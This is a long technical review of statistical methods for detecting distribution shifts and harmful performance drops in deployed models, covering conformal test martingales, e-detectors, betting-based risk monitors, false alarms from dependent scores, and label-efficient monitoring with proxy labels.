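Each such p-value is valid on its own, but as Hennhöfer and colleagues note, the p-values depend on one another because they all use the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain too few high scores, normal patients will keep getting low p-values, and a gambler who notices can build up wealth by betting on them even though nothing has changed.

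Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, deal with this by taxing every bet. Their betting function, as Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, write it, is

b(η, p) = 1 + κ[η(p − ½) − |η|ε(p)]

Here p is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, η is the size and direction of the bet, and κ is a scaling constant. The tax rate ε is a bound on the reference sample's error that holds with probability 1 − δ. A standard choice for n reference scores is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.043 when n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The gambler can then make money only if the average p moves more than 0.043 away from one half. Including the chance that the reference sample's error exceeds ε, the overall false-alarm probability is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or 0.0975 when α and δ are both 0.05.

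Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the tax by calculating the dependence exactly. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed and N_j of the first t − 1 stream scores fell into gap j, the probability that the next one falls there is

π_j = (1 + N_j) / (n + t)

With four reference scores, for example, each of the five gaps starts with probability 1/5. If the first patient's score lands in the top gap, that gap is probably wide, and its probability for the second patient rises to 2/6. The gambler assigns probabilities q_j to the gaps before seeing the next score, and the gambler's wealth is then multiplied by q_j/π_j for the gap where the score lands. The wealth is a martingale under any distribution, so the false-alarm probability is at most α, with no allowance for δ.

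That probability is an average over possible reference samples, but a hospital has only one. Shaer's guarantee applies to the hospital's actual sample unless that sample is misleading, which is arguably closer to what the hospital needs. This exception cannot be removed entirely. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test keeps its false-alarm probability at or below α for every possible reference sample and every distribution, its power is also at most α.

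The exact odds also become less sensitive to a shift over time, because the counts N_j include data from after the shift and the odds gradually adjust to the new distribution. If the shift is present from the start, the average signal is multiplied by (n + 1)/(n + t), which is about one half once the stream is as long as the reference sample. This is a milder form of contamination, because the reference sample itself stays clean.

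The user must also choose in advance what kind of change to bet on. Kuang and Xia's "order" bet is on scores moving up or down, and their "dispersion" bet is on scores moving from the centre to both ends or the reverse. In their tests with 1,000 reference scores, three shifts changed the shape of the distribution symmetrically. After 1,000 observations, the order bet, Shaer's method and the standard conformal martingale had detected almost none of them, while the dispersion bet had detected nearly all. A portfolio that gives each bet half the initial wealth also detected nearly all, and its wealth is always at least half that of the better bet.

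Exact odds help most when the reference sample is small. Kuang and Xia monitored streams of badly corrupted small photographs, using the uncertainty of a publicly available classifier of such photographs as the score. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect the corruption in 80% of trials.

| Reference images | Order bet | Portfolio | Standard martingale | Shaer's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
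| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | over 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

The correction ε explains much of the last column. At δ = 0.05, ε is 0.30 for 20 reference images and 0.19 for 50. With 20 images, the average p would have to rise from 0.50 to above 0.80 before Shaer's method began to accumulate evidence of a shift. With 1,000 reference scores and simple shifts in a normal distribution, the order bet needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than Shaer's method.

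### How much normal data a test needs

No betting strategy can make up for a shortage of normal data. After a permanent shift, the stream provides unlimited data about the new distribution but none about the old one. A few normal cases are not enough to rule out that the new distribution was the normal one all along. Kuang and Xia express this as an upper bound on power. A test that controls false alarms for every distribution can detect a shift no more often than the best single test at level α could tell, from the reference sample alone, that the sample did not come from the new distribution.

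In the running example, 100 reference patients would typically include 10 errors. The best test at level 0.05 rejects an error rate of 0.20 if there are 13 errors or fewer, and occasionally if there are 14. It has power 0.88. With this reference, every distribution-free monitor misses the doubling of the error rate at least 12% of the time, even if it runs indefinitely.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a similar limit for the normal data at the start of a stream. They therefore study detection delays as the shift comes later and later, which gives the test more normal data to learn from.

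### Two methods for late shifts

Liu and colleagues keep Shaer's tax and fixed reference but change how the gambler chooses the stake. Shaer's method learns one stake as the data arrive, and it requires the user to set a smoothing constant, a limit on the stake, a threshold below which the gambler doesn't bet, and a warm-up period. The best settings depend on when the shift occurs.

Liu and colleagues treat the problem as investing in three assets: cash, an asset that gains value when scores rise, and one that gains value when scores fall. A universal portfolio, which Thomas Cover introduced in 1991, averages over all fixed ways of dividing money among the assets and gives more weight to the divisions that have earned more so far. The method starts a new universal portfolio at every observation and funds it with a share of a single unit of wealth, much as in the restart scheme above. The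 user sets only α and δ, and the bound on false alarms is the same as for Shaer's method.

If the shift comes after t₀ normal observations, not knowing when it happens reduces log-wealth by about ln t₀ + 2 ln ln t₀. Computation time and memory both grow roughly with T² for a stream of T observations.

Liu and colleagues simulated a shift that raised the average score by one standard deviation, using 1,000 reference scores. As the normal period before the shift grew from 0 to 4,000 observations, the median delay of Shaer's method rose from 24 to 216 observations. With the 4,000-observation period, the new method detected 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, while Shaer's needed 245. When artificially corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for the new method and 245 for Shaer's. The older methods were faster only when the shift came after 125 clean photographs,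 because their warm-up period happened to prevent early losses.

These results suggest that the parameter-free method is the better choice for a late shift when the reference sample is large. Kuang and Xia also simulated shifts after 4,000 normal scores, but their order bet always needed at least about three quarters as many observations as Shaer's method. Their bound on the delay grows roughly with the square root of the normal period, while Liu's grows only with the logarithm of that period.

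Bhattacharyya and Ramdas keep the growing comparison sample of the standard conformal martingale and add restarts. They show that the standard martingale's detection delay can be proportional to T, the length of the normal period, and in one example it is at least 9% of T. With shares that add up to 1, their method has a false-alarm probability of at most α under any exchangeable data. Its delay is about (log T)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. No method can do better to first order when the shift is late.

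To reach that limit, the method must learn which scores have become more common. It divides the stream into short blocks and builds a histogram of the ranks in the latest complete block. During the next block, it reorders the ranks so that those that have become more common count as highest. For example, if a shift moves scores towards both extremes, very low and very high ranks both end up at the top. A bet on high ranks can then detect a change that a simple order bet would miss. The new ranks remain uniform on exchangeable data because the reordering depends only on earlier ranks.

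The optimality holds only in the limit of late shifts, and by the thousandth observation the full algorithm performs about 500,000 updates per step. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore simulated a simpler version with a fixed score and a single betting function, f(p) = 0.15p^(−0.85). The shift raised the average score by 1.2 standard deviations, and they ran 50 streams for each shift time. When the shift came latest, restarting made detection roughly 350 times faster.

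With more cautious bets, the benefit would be smaller than this figure suggests. On normal data, the chosen function typically multiplies the wealth by 0.35 at every observation, so a gambler who never restarts loses nearly everything almost at once. Many of the older method's recorded delays were also just 5T, the cutoff at which the simulation ended. Better evidence is that the new method's delay grew roughly in proportion to log T. The method raised false alarms in 0.1% of 1,000 unchanged streams of 2,000 observations each, although its level was 5%, partly because 44% of its wealth was still reserved for later starts.

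### The chance of a false alarm or its frequency

A test that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1 cannot also have a finite average run length, because on some unchanged streams it never raises an alarm, which makes the average infinite. A test with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 unchanged classifiers, each making 100 predictions a day. It should expect at most 50 false alarms in total from anytime-valid tests at level 0.05, however long they run, but about ten a day from detectors with an average run length of 10,000 predictions.

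The stricter guarantee makes detection slower as time goes on. Liu and colleagues show that, under this guarantee, the expected delay for some shift between times t and 2t is at least on the order of log(t/α)/D, even if the user knows both distributions. For the running example at t = 100,000 and α = 0.05, this is about 330 predictions. CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 needs about 110, regardless of when the shift occurs.

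The e-detectors of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also limit the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations to at most m/γ. With γ = 10,000, this probability is at most 10% over the first ten days of the running example. The bound holds for any exchangeable data.

The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If the hospital would withdraw the classifier and investigate for weeks, a false alarm is disruptive enough to justify a test that will probably never raise one. If an alarm only prompts a nurse to check 50 records, occasional false alarms do little harm, and a shorter detection delay matters more. The staff will also restart the monitor after each false alarm. An anytime-valid test uses its whole false-alarm allowance α on one run, so every restart needs a new allowance, whereas an average run length already describes how often false alarms will occur.

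## Why valid tests still raise false alarms on dependent streams

A conformal test martingale limits false alarms only if the scores are exchangeable when nothing has changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues, who provide such martingales in a Python package, state the false-alarm bound only for exchangeable scores. The scores of a deployed model are often not exchangeable, because one score helps predict the next. The test may then raise repeated alarms even though the model's performance has not declined.

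### How scores stop being exchangeable

Suppose errors in the running example cluster because difficult patients tend to arrive together. After an error, the classifier is wrong about the next patient with probability 0.40, and after a correct prediction with probability 1/15. The long-run error rate stays at 0.10. The wealth of the gambler from the previous section doubles on an error and shrinks to 8/9 of its value otherwise. After each error, the next bet multiplies the wealth by 0.40×2 + 0.60×0.889 = 1.33 on average, so the bet is no longer fair. The probability of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is about 17%, when it should be at most 5%.

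Seasons have a similar effect. If the classifier makes more errors every winter, January's scores rank high compared with autumn's, and the gambler profits. The alarm is correct in the narrow sense that the order of the scores carries information, but the staff would conclude that the classifier had deteriorated.

The way a monitor computes its scores can also make them dependent, even when the data are independent. If each day's score is the error rate over the last 30 days, consecutive scores share 29 days of data, and one bad day raises 30 scores in a row. Scores also become dependent when the model updates itself, because they drift as it learns, whether or not the data change.

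### Alarms on every clean run

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how much this matters for a monitor of forecasting models. *The Premise Is the Problem*, which they wrote with two colleagues, investigates the causes. Both studies use three published models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, each predicting the next 96 values of a series. The models are frozen, so their weights never change. The five public series cover weather, electricity use, road traffic and, in two cases, the oil temperature of electricity transformers.

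An adapter corrects each forecast with a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 steps. It updates them with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs every new error against its own uncertainty. The same errors feed the monitor, through the score

s_t = Σ e_(t,h)² / S_(t,h), summed from h = 1 to 96

where e_(t,h) is the error h steps ahead and S_(t,h) is the variance that the filter expects. The monitor ranks each score among the latest 250, bets with an average of 19 functions of the form f(p) = εp^(ε−1), and raises an alarm at a wealth of 20. The wealth then returns to 1.

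Han and Qu ran three versions of the monitor on uncorrupted data, using three models, five series and three random seeds. All 135 runs raised at least one alarm. If the scores had been exchangeable and the monitor had kept to its 0.05 level, at most about 7 runs should have raised one. The alarms continued when labels arrived 96 steps late, as they would in practice. The table shows results for the main version of the monitor under that delay.

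| Series | Time between values | Length in days | Alarms per run | Days between alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature (ETTh2) | 1 hour | 538 | 21–37 | 15–26 |
| Transformer temperature (ETTm1) | 15 minutes | 543 | 142–175 | 3.1–3.8 |
| Weather | 10 minutes | 273 | 238–299 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Electricity use | 1 hour | 816 | 37–57 | 14–22 |
| Road traffic | 1 hour | 542 | 23–33 | 16–24 |

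A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the false alarms, because the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent synthetic scores. A stricter threshold did not prevent them either. In a replay of 90 runs, every run still raised an alarm when the required wealth was a million.

Unlike the textbook method, the monitor ranks scores in a sliding window and resets its wealth, so it has no proven false-alarm bound of its own. The researchers therefore replayed saved scores through the textbook martingale, which raised an alarm in all 180 runs. E-detectors did no better. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with the one to five that exchangeable scores would have produced.

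### Labels that share their values

Each label consists of 96 consecutive values, so the labels at two successive steps share 95 of them. To isolate the effect of this overlap, *The Premise Is the Problem* uses a simulation in which the forecaster knows the true mean and noise variance. The score is then a moving sum,

s_i = ξ_i + ξ_(i+1) + … + ξ_(i+95)

where ξ_t is the squared noise at step t divided by its variance. If each ξ has variance v, each score has variance 96v. Two scores that are k steps apart share 96 − k terms, so their covariance is (96 − k)v and their correlation is

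(96 − k)/96

for k up to 96, and zero beyond that. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99, and scores 48 steps apart have one of 0.50. Exchangeable scores would have the same correlation at every distance. These scores are therefore not exchangeable, even though the forecaster is perfect and nothing ever changes.

One of the monitor's 19 bets shows how the overlap leads to alarms. It multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p, which is 2.24 at a p-value of 0.05, so four such p-values in a row turn a wealth of 1 into 25. With independent scores, four consecutive p-values of 0.05 or less have a probability of about 6 in a million. When neighbouring scores are nearly equal, one small p-value is usually followed by several more, and the bet multiplies the wealth each time as if the p-value were new evidence.

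The researchers compared labels that share their noise with labels that receive fresh noise at every step, keeping everything else the same. Each run had 20,000 steps. The table shows how many runs out of 60 caused the textbook martingale to raise an alarm. The ranges come from three sets of random tie-breaks.

| Scores come from | Forecast length | Fresh noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster that knows the truth | 96 | 2–3 | 58–59 |
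| An adapter that keeps learning | 96 | 1–2 | 54–55 |
| A forecaster that knows the truth | 24 | 0 | 58–59 |
| A forecaster that knows the truth | 192 | 1 | 58 |

This is the strongest result in either study, because the simulation rules out any real shift. It applies to any monitor that scores overlapping periods, including the hospital's 30-day error rate.

### A noise estimate that has not settled

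A self-updating model can cause alarms even when labels don't overlap. Han and Qu ran the complete adapter and monitor on synthetic data with a fixed pattern and independent noise. All 60 runs raised alarms, the first of them within 67 steps of the start of the test.

The later study traced these alarms to the adapter's estimate of the noise variance, which began too high and was still falling when monitoring started. Since the score divides by the expected variance, the average score climbed from 90.2 to 96.1 as the estimate fell toward the true value. That rise is less than half the score's standard deviation, but it lasted long enough for new scores to keep ranking above older ones. All eleven versions of the adapter that kept updating the estimate raised an alarm in 60 of 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed did so in only 1 to 3 of 60.

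The fixed estimate was about three times too large, and the average score was about 30 when it should have been 96. The error did no harm because a conformal p-value depends only on ranks, which a constant error in scale doesn't change. Lengthening the warm-up to 2,000 or 5,000 steps also removed the alarms.

On the real series, however, all 45 runs still raised alarms even with the noise estimate held fixed. The errors of the frozen models, with no adapter, also raised alarms in all 45 runs when the researchers fixed the scale of the scores in advance, and in 39 runs when the scale followed the latest 250 errors. Overlap doesn't fully explain the alarms either, because scores for the first forecast step alone share no labels and still led to alarms in 27 of 45 runs. Real forecast errors evidently depend on one another even before an adapter or overlap adds to the dependence.

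### Spacing the scores

One repair is to keep only every 96th score. For the simulated forecaster that is given the true data-generating process, the remaining scores use separate stretches of noise, so they are independent. *The Premise Is the Problem* proves that the false-alarm bound then holds again.

The proof does not cover an adapter that learns, because its current state depends on every earlier label. It also does not cover real series whose dependence lasts more than 96 steps. Scores for electricity use, for example, still have a correlation of 0.29 with scores from one week (168 hours) earlier.

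In practice, spacing out the scores made alarms much less frequent. With immediate labels, the textbook martingale raised an alarm on 3% of the spaced sequences, compared with 63% of equally long sequences of consecutive scores. Equal length matters because a shorter sequence gives a monitor fewer chances to raise an alarm. On the weather series, the alarm rate for spaced scores was higher, at 13%.

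When the researchers ran the monitor live on every 96th score, it still raised an alarm in 11 of 45 runs, although some of these alarms followed a large disturbance in the weather data and may have been justified. Alarms per score fell by only 42%, or by 17% with delayed labels, so most of the drop in alarms came from checking less often. For the frozen models' errors on a fixed scale, the monitor raised alarms in 26 of 45 runs even with the scores spaced out. Spacing also slows detection, because on an hourly series the monitor receives only one score every four days.

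### How the response to alarms made an error worse

Each alarm made the adapter give new data more weight by quadrupling the filter's uncertainty about its corrections and raising its assumed rate of change tenfold. The increase faded over 50 steps. In a one-dimensional filter with uncertainty P and noise variance R, each update corrects for a share P/(P + R) of the latest error. With P = 0.1 and R = 1, quadrupling P raises this share from 9% to 29%. Each alarm also suspended a rule that clips isolated extreme errors, on the assumption that large errors now reflected a lasting change.

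Han and Qu traced the consequences step by step on the weather series, using TimesFM 2.5. Shortly before step 18,536, the squared error rose from its usual level below 1 to between 8 and 37. The monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the tenfold increase never faded below eightfold and the clipping rule stayed off. When an extreme error arrived at step 18,536, the adapter's squared error reached 115,500, about twelve times the 9,800 it reached without the monitor. On the other two models, the same event pushed the error past the study's limit for divergence in all six runs.

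Quadrupling the uncertainty was enough to reproduce all six divergences, while the tenfold increase alone caused none in nine runs. In a wider set of 450 runs that included corrupted labels, removing only the quadrupling cut divergences from 60 to 1.

The most extreme damage occurred only when the adapter received all 96 values of each label at once, which is unrealistic because the last value would arrive 96 steps later. With realistic delays, no run on the clean weather data diverged, but the final error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the adapter without a monitor. The response also failed at its intended task, since on synthetic data with real shifts the monitored adapter recovered more slowly than the unmonitored one with all three seeds.

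### How far the evidence goes

The two studies share authors, data and most of their code, and both concern 96-step forecasts. The 135 runs are not independent, since they reuse five series and the random seeds only change how the monitor breaks ties. A simpler adapter and a separately developed one, ORCA, also produced scores that triggered alarms in every run, so the problem isn't specific to the Kalman filter. Nobody has yet shown how often it occurs with classifiers or in hospitals.

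More seriously, "clean" means only that nobody corrupted the data. A transformer's temperature over 18 months reflects the seasons and perhaps changes in how people used the equipment. Some of the alarms may therefore have been correct, so the counts in the first table are not false-alarm rates. In one test, shuffling the forecast errors across each whole series reduced the number of runs with an alarm from 45 to 5. This confirms that the order of the errors caused most of the alarms, but shuffling removes real shifts along with harmless dependence, so only the simulations establish that alarms occur when nothing has changed.

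### Measuring the false-alarm rate before deployment

Han and Qu recommend null calibration, which means running the deployed monitor on data without a shift, for as long as it will run in practice, and counting its alarms. Their monitor passed this check on independent synthetic scores, but the complete system raised alarms in every run on data that also had no shift. A useful check has to include the model's updates, the label delays and the overlap between scores.

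A hospital could replay its last normal year through the whole system. The staff could create more sequences by resampling blocks of several consecutive weeks, which preserves any dependence shorter than a block. They can't be sure the year was free of shifts, but they would learn how many alarms to expect from a year like it.

A standard test for correlation is a poor guide to whether the monitor will raise false alarms. In one simulation, the Ljung–Box test found dependence in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 2. On the weather series, the test found no dependence because a single extreme error dominated the calculation, yet the monitor raised more than a hundred alarms per run.

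### Bets that allow for dependence

The gambler can also account for the dependence, because a bet only has to be fair given the past. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives the example of a two-state Markov chain, in which the next outcome depends only on the present one. For the clustered errors above, a fair bet would use odds based on an error probability of 0.40 after an error and 1/15 after a correct prediction. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) develops tests of whether the transition probabilities of such a chain belong to a specified set. But if an outbreak on a ward affects errors for weeks, a chain that uses only the previous patient's outcome is the wrong model, and the guarantee again fails to hold.

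*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) requires only a range of probabilities for the next outcome after each history. Suppose the hospital believes that the chance of an error after an error is between 0.30 and 0.50. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.2 on an error and by 0.8 otherwise is fair over this whole range, because on average it breaks even at 0.50 and loses money at any lower probability. The probabilities may change from step to step within their ranges without invalidating the test.

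Kurečka and colleagues checked 148 cases in which the true system agreed with the model, running each 300 times. The false-alarm rate stayed below 0.05 in every case. All the systems were simulated, so a correct model existed. A hospital would have to estimate its ranges from data, and the monitor would raise false alarms if they were too narrow or miss real shifts if they were too wide.

### Monitoring the frozen model

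When a model updates itself, staff can run a frozen copy alongside it and monitor the copy's errors. This avoids alarms caused by the updates and makes lasting shifts easier to see. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, the adapter absorbed an artificial lasting shift within 96 steps, after which its errors showed little sign of the shift. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level for at least 2,000 steps.

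An e-detector with a threshold of 400 detected the shift in the frozen model's errors in 28 of 45 runs within 960 steps. It raised no alarms in the matching runs without a shift, and it detected nothing in the adapter's errors. Over the full test period, a version that used every 96th score detected 43 of 45 shifts but also raised alarms in 8 of 45 runs without one. Because the frozen model's errors still depend on one another, the threshold does not guarantee a limit on false alarms, and the staff would have to calibrate it on normal data.

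## Tracking the model's loss with full, few or no labels

Most of the tests so far raise an alarm when the data change, whether or not the classifier makes more mistakes. A test on the loss raises an alarm only when the expected loss exceeds a stated limit, however the data change. Measuring the loss directly requires labels, which can be hard to get, so much of the recent work is on methods that need few labels or none.

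### Changes that do no harm

In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) compared the two kinds of alarm for a question-answering service. A language model scores a list of possible answers using documents from several separate collections, and the service returns every answer that scores below a threshold (a low score means a good fit). A miss occurs when the returned set omits the right answer. This depends only on which side of the threshold the right answer's score falls, so the scores can change a great deal without causing an extra miss.

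Dubey and Huo made three such harmless changes to simulated streams and compared two monitors, a betting test on the misses and a conformal test martingale. The table gives the share of streams on which each monitor raised an alarm. The allowed false-alarm probability was 0.05, and the normal miss rate was 0.10.

| Stream | Monitor of misses | Conformal test martingale |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.018 | 0.027 |
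| Three score changes that leave every miss the same | 0.003, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.142, 0.964, 0.969 |
| Miss rate rises to 0.123 | 0.603 | 0.343 |
| Miss rate rises to 0.146 or more | 0.987–0.988 | 0.970–0.975 |

The martingale worked as designed, because the scores were no longer exchangeable, but an operator responding to its alarms would have looked for a fault that didn't exist. The monitor of misses ignored harmless changes and still detected more of the harmful shifts than the martingale did.

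In a second experiment, Dubey and Huo replayed the scores of the language model Qwen2.5 on a multiple-choice benchmark. After 500 questions, each stream switched to a single subject, and a separate audit classified the stream as harmful if the model got too many answers wrong in that subject. Within 5,000 questions, the monitor raised an alarm on all 210 harmful streams and on none of the 222 harmless or unchanged ones. It also raised no alarm on the 18 streams that the audit could not classify.

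### Bounding the risk before and after deployment

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm with two bounds. From a labelled reference sample, they compute an upper bound U on the original risk R_S, which is too low with probability at most δ_S. As labels arrive from the stream, they update a confidence sequence for the deployed risk R_T. Its lower limit L_t is ever too high with probability at most δ_T. The alarm comes when

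L_t > U + ε

where ε is the tolerance. If the shift is harmless, R_T is at most R_S + ε, so an alarm requires one of the two bounds to be wrong. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, however often the staff check. The loss must lie within a known range, because otherwise a few rare, enormous losses could dominate the risk without appearing in the sample.

Suppose the classifier in the running example made 100 errors on 1,000 reference patients, and the hospital sets δ_S and δ_T at 0.025 each. The exact binomial upper bound on the original error rate is 0.12. The table assumes that monitoring begins on the day the error rate rises to 0.20 and the confidence sequence uses the best possible bets for that rate.

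| Tolerance ε | Error rates that count as harmful | Lower bound needed for an alarm | Predictions until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.10 | 0.12 | 140 |
| 0.02 | above 0.12 | 0.14 | 270 |
| 0.05 | above 0.15 | 0.17 | 1,210 |
| 0.08 | above 0.18 | 0.20 | no reliable alarm |

A larger tolerance prevents alarms over small rises but makes larger rises slower to detect. In the last row, the shift is harmful by the hospital's definition, but the monitor will probably miss it because uncertainty about the original error rate uses up the remaining 0.02. Increasing the reference data to 10,000 patients would lower the upper bound to about 0.106 and reduce the delay at a tolerance of 0.05 from 1,210 predictions to about 540.

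The choice of bound matters as much. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.143 from the same 1,000 patients, so the delay at a tolerance of 0.05 exceeds 20,000 predictions. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found in simulations that bounds that adapt to the observed variance detected harmful shifts sooner and more often.

They also tested the method on corrupted images. A small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits with motion blur, digits with a zigzag drawn across them, and digits moved within the frame. Only moving the digits consistently caused an alarm at a tolerance of 10%, although a person would probably find that change the least disturbing of the three. Another test added three levels of fog to colour photographs, using a classifier that returns a set of possible labels. Only the heaviest fog consistently made the sets omit the right label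 too often. Someone judging these shifts by eye, or by their size in the input data, could easily have been wrong about how much they harmed the models' predictions.

### The weight of a good history

If the risk changes over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average expected loss since monitoring began. This lets them drop the assumption that all the deployed data come from one distribution, but the test is then very slow to detect a late shift. Suppose the classifier works normally for 100 days, and then its error rate doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The running error rate reaches 0.15 only 100 days after the shift, and it takes 233 days to reach 0.17, the level needed for an alarm in the table. A tighter bound would not solve the problem, because the running error rate stays within the tolerance for the first 100 days after the shift, and an alarm during that time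 would count as false.

The GLIDE software documentation, *Monitors*, describes this inertia and recommends averaging only the most recent batches when sensitivity to new shifts matters. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention another remedy, starting a new test at every step, as e-detectors do. This guarantees an average run length instead of limiting the probability of a false alarm.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the present risk instead of its average. The shift counts as harmful as soon as the expected loss, given everything observed so far, exceeds a fixed limit r. A gambler bets on this with the wealth

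M_t = M_(t−1) · (1 + λ_t(z_t − r))

where z_t is the latest loss, between 0 and 1, and λ_t is a stake between 0 and 1/r that depends only on earlier losses. While the risk is at most r, no stake makes money on average, so Ville's inequality applies and the alarm comes at a wealth of 1/δ.

If the hospital sets r at 0.15, the best stake against an error rate of 0.20 is 0.39. An error then multiplies the wealth by 1.33, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.94. The wealth takes about 330 predictions to reach 20, compared with 1,210 in the earlier table. It takes fewer mostly because a fixed limit requires no allowance for uncertainty about the original error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can also use a fixed limit.

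Nobody knows the new error rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues set the stake from the mean m and variance v of past losses:

λ = (m − r) / (v + (m − r)²)

They replace negative values with zero and cap the stake at half its maximum. The gambler therefore doesn't bet while past losses average less than the limit, and loses wealth more slowly during a long normal period. But if m covers the whole history, it rises as slowly as the running risk. Using only the latest 50 predictions lets m react within days but causes some mistaken bets. In the running example, a window of that size contains enough errors to prompt a bet about 12% of the time when nothing has changed. These bets lose money on average, and Timans and colleagues' bound on the delay still grows with the time before the shift.

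The method does not require independent losses, but this only partly solves the problem of clustered errors. In the earlier clustering example, the risk rises to 0.40 after each error. That exceeds the hospital's limit of 0.15, so the false-alarm guarantee does not apply. The hospital would have to raise its limit or accept that some alarms will reflect a cluster of difficult patients.

### Three tests of the betting monitor

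Timans and colleagues tried their monitor on three tasks, with the limit and the false-alarm probability both set to 0.10. In the first, a detector had to separate ordinary photographs from pictures of house numbers, and the share of house numbers rose in steps. In the second, a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images labelled land use over the next five years. Its sets of possible labels omitted the right one slightly less often in the second of those five years, then much more often. The third used about 12,000 recordings from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out, and a model trained only on data from its healthy state.

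In each task, they monitored many decision thresholds for the model at once and removed a threshold when its wealth reached 10. The list of acceptable thresholds shrank as the shift grew, and an empty list meant the model itself needed updating. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold remains.

The betting monitor had the shortest delays among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. A simple running average of the losses often reacted sooner but raised too many false alarms. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, that average had no confidence bound around it. Another method in the comparison, more similar to their test, controlled false alarms but reacted more slowly than the betting monitor.

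### Replacing the model while monitoring continues

All these guarantees concern one fixed model. If the hospital installs an updated classifier, the bound on the old one's error rate doesn't apply to the new one. Dubey and Huo therefore choose the new model first, and only then draw a fresh labelled sample to compute an upper bound on the model's miss rate, called the allowance. The gambler then bets that the miss rate exceeds the allowance, and carries accumulated wealth over from one model to the next.

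Each allowance has some chance of being too low, and these chances add up over many updates. Dubey and Huo therefore divide a total error budget δ_cal among all the allowances, including any that the operator computes and discards. If the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ_e, the probability of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most δ_e + δ_cal.

In one experiment, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters was replaced with one of 0.5 billion, with a target miss rate of 10%. The smaller model missed 8.9% of answers with a threshold set on fresh data and 15.4% with the old model's threshold. But the allowance calculated from 100 fresh questions was 17.5%, so a miss rate of 15.4% would not count as a violation. A monitor based on a small labelled sample can therefore be valid but too lenient to be useful.

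### A few true labels and many proxies

Hospital staff may be able to confirm the diagnosis of only 10 patients a day. A second model could supply labels for everyone, but its mistakes would bias the measured error rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the few true labels to correct that bias. For a batch with n labelled and N unlabelled cases, they estimate the risk as

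R̂ = A + η(B − C)

A is the average true loss on the labelled cases. B is the average loss on the unlabelled cases, computed from the proxy labels, and C is computed the same way on the labelled cases. If staff choose the labelled cases at random, B and C have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the proxy is.

Suppose the classifier is wrong about 3 of the 10 labelled patients, an estimated error rate of 0.30. According to the proxy, the classifier is wrong about 4 of these 10 (0.40) but only 27 of the other 90 (0.30). The labelled patients were evidently harder than usual, so with η = 1 the estimate falls to 0.30 + (0.30 − 0.40) = 0.20.

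The best weight η depends on how closely the true and proxy losses agree:

η* = Cov(true loss, proxy loss) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(proxy loss)]

At this weight, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ²N/(n + N) times that of the labelled average alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two losses. With 10 labels, the estimate is as precise as a labelled average from about 18 labels if the correlation is 0.7, but only 11 if it is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from earlier batches and apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the corrected estimates. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because η depends only on past data.

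Proxies shortened the detection delay modestly in the experiments. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, and the allowed false-alarm probability was a lenient 0.25. For an image classifier exposed to growing noise, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with proxies and 800 without, a fifth less delay. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. When the classifier's own confidence served as the proxy, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

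They also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and with true labels alone the alarm came at about step 530. With proxy labels from other language models, the alarm came between step 509 for the weakest labeller and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1, which shortened the delay by 8% to 32%. The harder questions were ones that a Qwen model had answered wrongly. This may have put the other Qwen models at a disadvantage as labellers, so the labellers' ranking may partly reflect the choice of questions.

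### Estimating errors without labels

If no labels arrive, the monitor must use a proxy for the loss. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. The simplest monitor applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to these predicted errors. But the predictions are often inaccurate, so the paper uses them only to separate high-error cases from the rest.

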